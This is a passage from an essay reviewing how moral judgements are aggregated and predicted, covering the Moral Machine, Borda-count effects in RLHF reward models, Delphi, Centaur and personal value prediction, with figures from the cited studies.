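| Who crosses legally | Share of dilemmas | Age-first users (40%) spare | Law-first users (60%) spare |
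|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 50% | the young | the old |
| Only the young person | 25% | the young | the young |
| Only the old person | 25% | the young | the old |

The young survive in all of the first group's choices and a quarter of the second group's, or 55% overall. The effect is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in favour of the young, even though 60% of users would spare the old if nothing else differed. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's true preference even when every respondent is rational.

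This happens because the effect combines the direction of a preference with its strength, meaning how often the feature decides the choice. Age always decides the first group's choice but often doesn't decide the second's. The result therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas as well as on people's views. If all the pedestrians in the example crossed legally, the same users would produce an effect of −0.20.

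It can be right to account for how strongly people hold a preference. The average effect does this, and it correctly shows how often users will spare the young across dilemmas like those on the site. Counting how many users favour the young would be misleading for this purpose, because nearly everyone can slightly favour a feature that hardly ever changes a decision. However, it is a mistake to report the average effect as the view of a majority.

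The room for error depends on the size of the effect. Abramson and colleagues show how to calculate limits on the share of people who prefer a feature, and the same can be done roughly for the Moral Machine. An effect of 0.49 for age could in principle arise if 49% of users always spared the young and everyone else leaned very slightly the other way. That pattern is far-fetched, so it is a fair guess that most users favored the young. For weaker effects, such as those for social status and fitness, the limits are too wide to establish much about what most users prefer. No preference reversed between men and women or between political camps, but that finding doesn't help here because it relies on the same kind of average within each group.

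### The voting rule inside preference training

A similar averaging takes place in reinforcement learning from human feedback, when the reward model (the one that predicts raters' judgements) learns to score answers from comparisons between pairs of them. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

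where $u$ is the score. There is only one $u$, as if all the comparisons came from one slightly erratic person. In fact they come from many people, and the reward model does not know which of them made which choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model learns in this situation. They call whatever affects the raters' choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", and the rater's identity is one example. If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up and the data are unlimited, the reward model ranks answers by

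$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. This is Borda count in a slightly different form. The developers have held an election under a particular voting rule, probably without meaning to.

To show what can go wrong, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Say that 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. The average is +1.2 per user, so the chatbot should mention the grant to do the most good overall. But an answer that mentions it loses four comparisons out of five, so training on those comparisons teaches the chatbot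 to leave it out.

More data would not fix this. If the information were worth only +2 to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be better policy, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when choices show only which answer a person prefers, no method can always recover the average value of each answer. They don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

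Borda count also rewards insincerity. Suppose three raters rank three answers x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z. Answer x wins with eight points to seven for y. If the two raters in the minority dishonestly rank x last, x falls to six points and y wins with seven. A rater who knows how the training works can do this to pull the model towards their own moral views.

They also tested the effect of hidden context on real comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The test set paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both halves, without labels showing which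 standard applied, did so 25.1% of the time.

Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals a conflict. Choosing answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4% in the best case, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Because the hidden difference was in the instructions rather than in anyone's moral outlook, the experiment shows that pooling conflicting standards has real effects, but not how large they are for moral disagreement.

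### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much value users can lose in the worst case when one model serves them all. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. To get a method's distortion, they divide the highest average value any model could give users by the average value the method's model gives them, and take the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method's model always does as well as the best possible model. They say standard training serves a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

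In their model people choose with some randomness, and a number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow values. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. So even the best method could, for an unlucky population, deliver only about 40% of the average value that was possible.

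People's choices reveal less about how strongly they feel as those choices become more consistent. When choices are noisy, someone who barely prefers an answer picks it only slightly more than half the time, so the overall proportions partly reflect strength of preference. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, mild and strong preferences produce the same choices.

For large $\beta$, the distortion of standard training is at least about twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. For large $\beta$, its distortion stays at the minimum with or without this limit.

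That is a strong argument for using Nash learning to raise average satisfaction, but Nash learning doesn't make the model represent people who disagree. In the three-group cycle, with no limit on how far training may go, the model would favour care, fairness and loyalty a third of the time each. In the two-group example at the start of this section, it would say yes every time, because the only comparison is between yes and no, and yes wins. The figures from Gölz and colleagues are limits for the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much any actual chatbot loses. They also assume that the average value across users should be maximised, a moral position that an advocate for the minority might reject.

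### The case for pooling anyway

A car with failed brakes must either swerve or drive straight on, even if people are split 58% to 42% in favor of swerving. Wu and Bodhwani, who argue for representing disagreement, accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose an action. If someone's values must guide the car, pooling the views of a million people is an obviously appealing alternative to leaving the choice to an engineer.

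Noothigattu and colleagues turned this idea into a working system. People compare pairs of outcomes, and software estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the number and age of the victims. It then averages these weights into one profile. When a dilemma arises, the system uses this profile in place of the voters to pick the outcome their vote would favour. They built the system from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. They meant it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding a crash had failed and the law had not settled the matter.

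Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged profile against a Borda vote among the separate models of the voters. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas and 95.1% of ten-option ones. This shows that averaging the weights changes few outcomes, but not that the models were right about the voters. Each voter had supplied about 14 choices, from which the software had to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 choices per voter led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices led to it 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few, and point to later work by Kim and colleagues that predicted choices on the site more accurately. That work assumed that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's choices help to estimate each person's weights.

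They also proved that nearly every common voting rule picks the same winner when applied to the averaged profile. This seems to make the choice of voting rule less important, but the result depends on replacing the voters with a single set of weights plus random noise, and a single set of weights can't produce a cycle. If the population's preferences did form a cycle, the averaging would have erased it before the vote.

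Pooling can also find compromises. Suppose 51% of people rank three rules for allocating kidneys in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote even though 49% of people rank it last. Under Borda count the winner is B, which everyone ranks first or second. People who lose such a vote may accept the result if the procedure gave their views equal weight and led to an outcome they find tolerable. This seems to be the best defence of an aggregate profile, because it holds even if the profile doesn't describe anyone's views.

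### What happens to minorities

A united 40% minority will lose every two-option vote in which a united majority disagrees with it. The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to this old worry about democracy. Averaging people's weights gives minorities more influence than voting case by case, and the difference can be calculated geometrically.

Draw each group's weights as an arrow, with one axis for each feature, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two arrows. If the arrows have the same length and dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a share $\theta/180°$ of the dilemmas. A minority with a share $\alpha$ of the population then gets its way in a share $\varphi/\theta$ of those disputes, where

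$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

The minority's influence shrinks as it disagrees with the majority more often. When the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, a 40% minority prevails in 37% of the disputes, close to its share of the population. It prevails in 26% when they disagree on five-sixths of dilemmas, and in none when they disagree on all of them.

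Minority rights involve more than winning a fair share of disputes. Awad and colleagues found that users tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. A homeless person can reasonably object that no vote, however fair, should make their life count for less. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that using gender and profession to decide who lives may be contentious, and their system allows for such objections by applying legal constraints before it consults the voters. A rule like Germany's ban on distinguishing victims by personal features would forbid most of what the system learned, because 20 of its 23 features count characters of particular types, such as female doctors or elderly men. The protection would then come entirely from the law rather than from the aggregate profile.

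### Popular and right

Noothigattu and colleagues note that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on ethical principles. They suggest using society's opinion as a substitute if nobody can supply the correct answer. They also quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that pooling many people's moral views may give a better result than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

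Individual mistakes cancel out only if they fall in different directions, and many moral mistakes in history were shared by most people. In those cases, adding voters measures the shared prejudice more precisely but does not remove it. The problem may be worse on a website where people answer quickly and with little information, because they may all fall back on the same stereotypes.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related criticism of the claim that the voting system reaches "credible" decisions, since being credible is different from being ethical. It adds that the designers of the Moral Machine made an ethical choice themselves when they left out race and ethnicity. That omission is hard to fault, but it undercuts the idea that the public's answers can replace ethical principles, because the designers applied a principle before the public answered anything.

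The "utilities" in the voting system describe how strongly website visitors favoured one group of victims over another, whereas utilitarians seek to maximise the total welfare of everyone affected. Saying that the aggregate choice maximises utility therefore doesn't show that it is right. A strong preference among onlookers for saving athletes is no evidence that athletes have more to lose. Noothigattu and colleagues object to a similar step in a proposal for kidney exchange, pointing out that if people favour a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

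Public opinion still matters because, as Awad and colleagues point out, people won't buy or tolerate self-driving cars whose rules they find repugnant. That is a reason to know the aggregate view and to expect trouble when departing from it, but it is far from a sufficient reason to build that view into the car.

### Predicting a vote and holding one

Reproducing a population's moral choices exactly would not by itself give a model the right to decide on that population's behalf, just as predicting an election perfectly does not give an opinion poll the power to put anyone in office. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, although he and two colleagues on the project also co-authored the proposal to use its data to automate decisions.

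Visitors to the Moral Machine site were playing what Awad and colleagues call a "serious game". Unlike an election, it had no defined electorate, and its players didn't know that they were deciding anything, had no time to hear arguments and couldn't reverse the decision at a later vote. The 1.3 million "voters" also had no special connection to the people whom a car might hit. A large data set can make the estimates more precise, but it doesn't make answers to a game count as consent.

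The objection is weaker when the people affected take part knowingly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version of their method for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work and answered carefully, and many made up to 100 comparisons each. The calculations are much the same as for the self-driving car, and the sample is tiny by comparison, but the result has a far better claim to authority because the voters had a stake in the decision and knew what their answers were for.

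## Models trained on human moral judgements

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to make decisions on people's behalf. Other researchers have had the more modest aim of predicting what people will choose. They train a model on some of the judgements in a data set and score it on the rest, the held-out judgements, so that it can't score well by memorising answers.

### What a simple theory of the Moral Machine misses

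*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses 15.2 million Moral Machine choices, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It starts from a theory with only 22 adjustable numbers. The theory gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It lowers a side's total if the car would have to swerve to save that side, and lowers it again if the pedestrians there are crossing illegally. The Bradley–Terry formula, also used in preference training, turns the two totals into the probability that people save each side.

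The rival predictor was a neural network with over 3,000 parameters. It received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way that fitted the data. The researchers trained both models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the other 20%. The theory predicted better with small samples, but the network overtook it with large ones, so people's choices must have contained some regularity that the theory did not capture.

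In a data set this large, the theory's worst errors may be faults in the data, so looking at them may not reveal that regularity. In the most extreme case, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let it kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. That gap is too wide to be chance variation among 649 people, so something probably went wrong in the recording.

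The general problem is easy to write down. Let $y$ be the observed answer, $f$ the true pattern in people's choices and $g$ the theory's prediction. The theory's average squared error is then

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is noise in the data that no improvement to the theory can remove. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. This works once the network's own errors are small compared with the noise. They call the method scientific regret minimization, because it faults a theory only for errors that it could have avoided.

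The theory's and the network's predictions differed most in dilemmas where a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one, the theory predicted that 69.9% of people would let the car kill the human, and the network predicted 27.2%. Of the 2,541 respondents, 30.1% chose to do so. The theory added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. People seem to follow a rule that humans come before animals, whoever has the right of way. The researchers added that rule to the theory, along with a similar one favouring the young over the old and others they found over four rounds of comparison.

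| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Starting theory plus six rules, such as humans over animals | 76.0% |
| Final theory after four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma (not held out) | 80.4% |

The final theory predicts as well as the network, and anyone can read its weights. Adding the first six rules raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, although the starting theory had often predicted the wrong majority choice in dilemmas that pitted humans against animals. A large error about one kind of dilemma can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy.

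The last row of the table is the best available estimate of how well a predictor could do from the dilemma alone, but it is too high because it relies on observed majorities, which exaggerate agreement when few people answer a dilemma. The final theory is therefore probably less than 3.6 points below the true limit.

Patterns found by searching through data can arise by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of theirs on 2,086 new participants recruited online. In the first experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11% to 28% less often when the human was a criminal. In the second, they were lenient towards children crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Ten of the twelve comparisons in that experiment matched the predictions.

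The third pattern concerned dilemmas without a crossing signal. When a woman or an athlete stood in front of the car, participants saved them at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. Participants treated a man or a large person in the same position almost as if that person were crossing illegally. All eight comparisons matched the predictions. The experiments confirm that the patterns exist in a new sample of people, but they do not show that anyone would defend these patterns on reflection.

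### A model small enough to take apart

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, with only 104,000 parameters. Its input is a list of the characters on each side and how many there are of each, rather than text. The data came from Moral Machine users who filled in the optional survey. Of 5.4 million records, the researchers held out 1.7 million with unique scenarios, and the model correctly predicted 77.1% of those choices.

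No accuracy ceiling is reported for these choices, and the 80.4% from the earlier work doesn't apply because it describes a different selection of choices. Still, a readable list of weights, a network with a few thousand parameters and a transformer with 104,000 parameters all reached about 77% accuracy. This suggests that most of the remaining error comes from people disagreeing about the same dilemma, and that a bigger model given the same information would be only slightly more accurate.

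Goel and colleagues then generated 20,000 artificial scenarios to estimate how each type of character affects the model's choice, after adjusting for the number of characters on each side. A pregnant woman's presence raised the probability that the model would spare her side by 12 percentage points, while a criminal's lowered it by 10 and an old woman's by 6. A homeless person's presence lowered it by 4 points, about the same as a cat's, which lowered it by 5.

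They were less successful at finding where in the network these weights arise. They identified 45 of the 256 units in one layer as important to a moral score they had derived from the model itself. Disabling those units reduced the model's agreement with the score from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would give 77.7%, so the disabled units account for less than a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing.

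Goel and colleagues conclude that moral competence does not require a large pretrained model. "Moral competence" is too broad a term for their system, which takes as input 23 facts about each side of a car crash and cannot represent a lie or a broken promise.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million examples

Delphi was a much broader attempt. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021 with a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a verdict. It labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". The full account is in Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

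The researchers started with a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on common-sense questions. They fine-tuned it further on their Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples of moral judgements drawn from four existing data sets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations and rules of thumb. The smallest part has 21,000 examples, from a set of situations chosen to be unambiguous.

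The 1.7 million examples come from a smaller number of separate human judgements, because software generated some examples from others. In one case, it turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a second example by replacing "kind" with "rude" and changing the answer from yes to no. It also combined actions with different contexts and varied the grammar and punctuation. These variants help a model handle different wordings, but they add no new human judgements.

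Delphi's best-known test result is an accuracy of 92.8% on 1,000 held-out items. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided whether it counted as correct. This is more lenient than asking people for their own verdict and checking whether Delphi's matches, since someone who thinks an action is wrong may still find "it's okay" a plausible answer. On a question that divides people evenly, both answers might count as correct.

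Many of the items also seem to have been easy. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. For the automatic tests, the researchers combined "good" with "up to you", so the model only had to classify actions as bad or not bad.

The comparison with other models also requires care. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training gives language models only a limited moral sense, and that developers need to teach them morality explicitly. But a few examples can't have taught GPT-3 much morality, so its gain of nearly 23 points suggests that much of the gap arose because it hadn't been shown what kind of answer the test required. All these models are also several generations old, so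 their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

The better evidence for Delphi comes from 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves by adding layers of context to simple actions. Whenever the context changed people's judgement, Delphi's changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also changed by the right amount. So Delphi had learned something about how circumstances affect moral judgements, although it still made mistakes that people rarely make, on questions such as whether to commit genocide to create jobs.

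### Whose outlook Delphi learned

The moral judgements used to train Delphi came mostly from white, educated Americans doing paid tasks online. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi had picked up the outlook of these annotators. They rewrote the statements in standard moral questionnaires as prompts, using several wordings of each, and scored Delphi's answers.

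Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty in the Moral Foundations Theory questionnaire. On another questionnaire, it scored higher on personal autonomy than on community and religion. It also agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Earlier surveys had found this combination among young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who supply moral judgements for training data.

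Delphi's judgements did not always match those of people with similar questionnaire scores. Psychologists have used stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, to distinguish people who base morality on harm from those who don't. People with scores like Delphi's tend to find such acts permissible, but Delphi condemned all five that Fraser and colleagues tried. It also condemned 11 of 16 acts that people consider odd but not immoral, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

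The test can't show that the workers' outlook caused the result. Nobody had recorded their politics, so Fraser and colleagues inferred a liberal leaning from studies of similar workers. The text used to train the original T5 model may also have pushed Delphi the same way. Whatever the cause, Delphi has a single moral profile for a country with several. On abortion, an early version gave the verdict "It's murder", and a later one gave "It's acceptable". Each version could represent only one side of a divided public. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases.

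### Description or verdict

The first public account of Delphi described it as a model of "descriptive" ethics, meaning that its outputs reflected people's judgements and were not claims about what was right. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) replied that an output such as "it's wrong" is a moral verdict, whatever the system's makers intend. They argued that if the aim were to describe what people think, the researchers should have compared Delphi with surveys and other established methods.

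Talat and colleagues pointed out that a description of a population should include conflicting moral judgements, whereas a system that must give one verdict has to resolve them. Training on pooled answers resolves them in favour of the average view. Averaging works for guesses of an ox's weight because the ox has a true weight and the errors cancel out. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have an answer of that kind, and give discrimination against Roma people in Europe as an example of something that is widely accepted in some areas but still wrong. They call the approach "populism without democracy" because it follows the majority without letting anyone argue with it.

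Part of this objection goes too far. A system that reported "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would be describing people's views, even if some users treated its answer as advice. Delphi's website showed visitors only the verdict, without attributing it to anyone. The researchers' language added to the confusion. A later version of the preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), says that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". It also reports that the public submitted over four million queries.

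In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues instead claim that Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels. They now describe the system as predicting the moral judgements of American participants. They write that releasing the judgements does not mean endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. This answers the charge of mislabelling fairly well, though the paper still calls its data a "moral textbook".

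They also defend learning from examples, arguing that fixed rules fail when they conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings, and that a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They acknowledge that crowds share prejudices, and adopt a remedy from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of people's judgements about cases. He later argued for using principles of justice to correct those judgements.

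Jiang and colleagues tested such a correction on 8,094 statements that combined a human right with a type of person, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about social class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated many of the originals as claims about how the world is. Further training on crowd judgements of questions from the website, many about race, gender or other identities, reduced disagreement with the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

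Another version combined Delphi's answers with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. These corrections make sense for a system that people might consult, but they take it further from the aim of describing people's moral views, because an accurate description has to include any prejudices a population holds. The 2025 reply is persuasive when it comes to Delphi as a record of certain people's views, but justifying the corrected versions requires a moral argument as well as test results.

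### Centaur

Centaur (Binz and colleagues, 2025) extends the same approach from moral judgement to human behaviour in general. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices from about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote every experiment as text, including a participant's choices over a whole session. Centaur can therefore use a person's earlier choices to predict their next one, whereas the Moral Machine predictors were given only the dilemma.

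The experiments in Psych-101 fall into six categories: decision-making, memory, supervised learning, two kinds of task about choosing actions for reward, and a miscellaneous group. None of these is specifically about moral judgement. Any moral experiments must be part of a broader category, so Centaur's overall score is mostly evidence about other kinds of behaviour.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicted behaviour better than the best specialised model for each task. Da Pelo and colleagues also acknowledge that it generalised to some experiments that differed from its training data. Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but both groups of critics reject that interpretation.

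Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember a long list of words better than a short one, or an event better as time passes. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. A model that can fit any regular behaviour, human or not, doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

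They add that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. However, Da Pelo and colleagues note that the fine-tuning method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones, so the data could reshape the model much less than the ratio implies.

Another criticism concerns the translation of experiments into text. In one type of experiment, people must respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Centaur received a written description of the task that no human participants were given, so a match between its responses and theirs doesn't show that they did the same thing. The problem is smaller for moral dilemmas, which people usually read as text.

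Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether predicting people's choices accurately shows that a model works the way people do. They used the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards, and described it to other language models without training them on it. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Different mechanisms can evidently produce similar predictions, so a good fit isn't enough to identify the one people use.

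These arguments are convincing against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less if the aim is only to forecast choices, since a pollster doesn't need to know why people vote as they do. Prediction can also help with explanation indirectly. In the Moral Machine work, Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network that explained nothing by itself to find the rules missing from their readable theory.

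### New people and new kinds of dilemma

A model that scores well on held-out judgements has learned enough of the patterns in a data set to predict other judgements from the same source. The result extends to a whole population only if the people who made the judgements represent that population, which Moral Machine visitors and American crowdworkers do not.

A model's accuracy on one population does not show how well it predicts the judgements of another. Suppose a model learns the footbridge dilemma from Vietnamese respondents only, 66% of whom chose to push. Its best answer is "push", which matches 66% of new Vietnamese respondents but only 32% of Chinese ones. To detect this drop, researchers would have to test the model on a country left out of its training data, instead of on a random share of the answers. None of the headline accuracies for the Moral Machine models or Delphi comes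 from such a test. Delphi's answers about foreign customs suggest that one might find errors for some countries. Delphi correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

Moral views also change over time. Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on people's moral judgements can at best imitate those people at the time they supplied the data. A model trained on nineteenth-century judgements could have predicted held-out opinions about slavery from the same period very well.

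New kinds of dilemma are harder still. The held-out Moral Machine dilemmas were new combinations of the same twenty characters, so the models never had to judge an unfamiliar type of victim. Delphi accepts any text, so it will give a verdict even on subjects far from its training data. Most other research offers little evidence about such cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

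When Agrawal and colleagues added the rule that humans come before animals, their theory predicted choices better overall but mispredicted choices in dilemmas between criminals and animals. The rule held for the other human characters, and nothing about those characters indicated that people would make an exception for criminals. The researchers could correct this failure of extrapolation only because their data already included people's choices about criminals.

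## Predicting the moral choices of one person

A model can predict exactly how many people in a population would give each answer and still be wrong about most of them. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 would answer yes to a dilemma and 40 would answer no. A model predicts yes for all 40 people who would say no and for 20 of those who would say yes, and it predicts no for the other 40. Its total of 60 yes answers is correct because the 40 wrong yes predictions and the 40 wrong no predictions cancel out, but only 20 of its 100 individual predictions are correct.

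The error in the total is the difference between the number of false yeses and the number of false noes, while the number of people the model gets wrong is their sum. Few real models would get so many people wrong, but even the best single answer, yes for everyone, would match only 60 people. To do better, a model needs information that distinguishes people from one another, and it must use that information well.

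### Twenty choices about kidneys

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether language models can learn a person's moral preferences from that person's decisions. They used data from an earlier study in which 132 people each made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis, and each respondent saw a different, randomly generated series of pairs.

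The researchers gave each model 20 of a user's decisions and instructed it to represent that user's values and make the other 20 decisions as if it were the user. The models also made the same predictions without any examples. For comparison, the researchers fitted two simple learners, a decision tree and a small neural network, to each respondent's 20 examples alone. The decision tree sorted cases through at most four successive yes-or-no questions.

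| Predictor | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

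Four of the language models improved with examples and four got worse, so their average accuracy barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still 12 percentage points behind the decision tree. When indecision was included as a third option, the language models averaged 47.8% with examples, while the small network reached 76.1%.

The simple learners' scores show that people's choices were consistent enough to predict from 20 examples. The language models had this information in the prompt but mostly failed to use it. A likely reason is that a learner fitted from scratch starts with no tendencies in choices about kidneys, whereas a language model has strong tendencies from its training, and reading 20 examples does not change its weights.

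It is less clear how much of the 82.4% reflects views specific to the person. Most people favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, and a learner could infer this from almost any respondent's choices. Dickerson and colleagues did not report the score of a learner fitted to other respondents. If such a learner also reached about 80%, a person's own examples would add little to the prediction.

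There is some reason to think the personal part matters. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) starts from interviews in which people described different rules for allocating kidneys. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features in each patient's favour and chose the patient with more. These rules can lead to different choices between a 30-year-old with one child who has one drink a day and a 50-year-old with three children who doesn't drink. Someone who counts features picks the older patient, who has the advantage on children and drinking, while someone who treats one child the same as three, and cares more about age than alcohol, picks the younger one.

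Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant. Each model first transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the results into a choice. These models predicted choices at least as well as earlier kinds, and a reader can inspect their learned rules. The researchers point out that the variety of rules makes it hard for any single model to simulate a whole population.

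Even a good model of one person has limits, because people choose differently between the same two options on different days. Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions with the same participants made significantly different predictions. Twenty choices from one sitting may therefore partly reflect how the person was deciding that day.

Newer language models may learn more from examples than those in the kidney test, which date from 2024 and 2025. The gain by Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence for this, although DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length before answering, gained only one point.

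### Predicting one person's values

The World Values Survey allows a similar test with far more people. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) turned the answers of about 93,000 respondents into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of that person's statements, then predicted their answers to 39 other questions.

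In the easier version of the test, which merges answers that lean the same way, GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographic facts alone and 63.5% with 200 statements of the person's beliefs. Predicting the most common answer worldwide for everyone scored 65.0%, higher than any of these, without using any information about the person.

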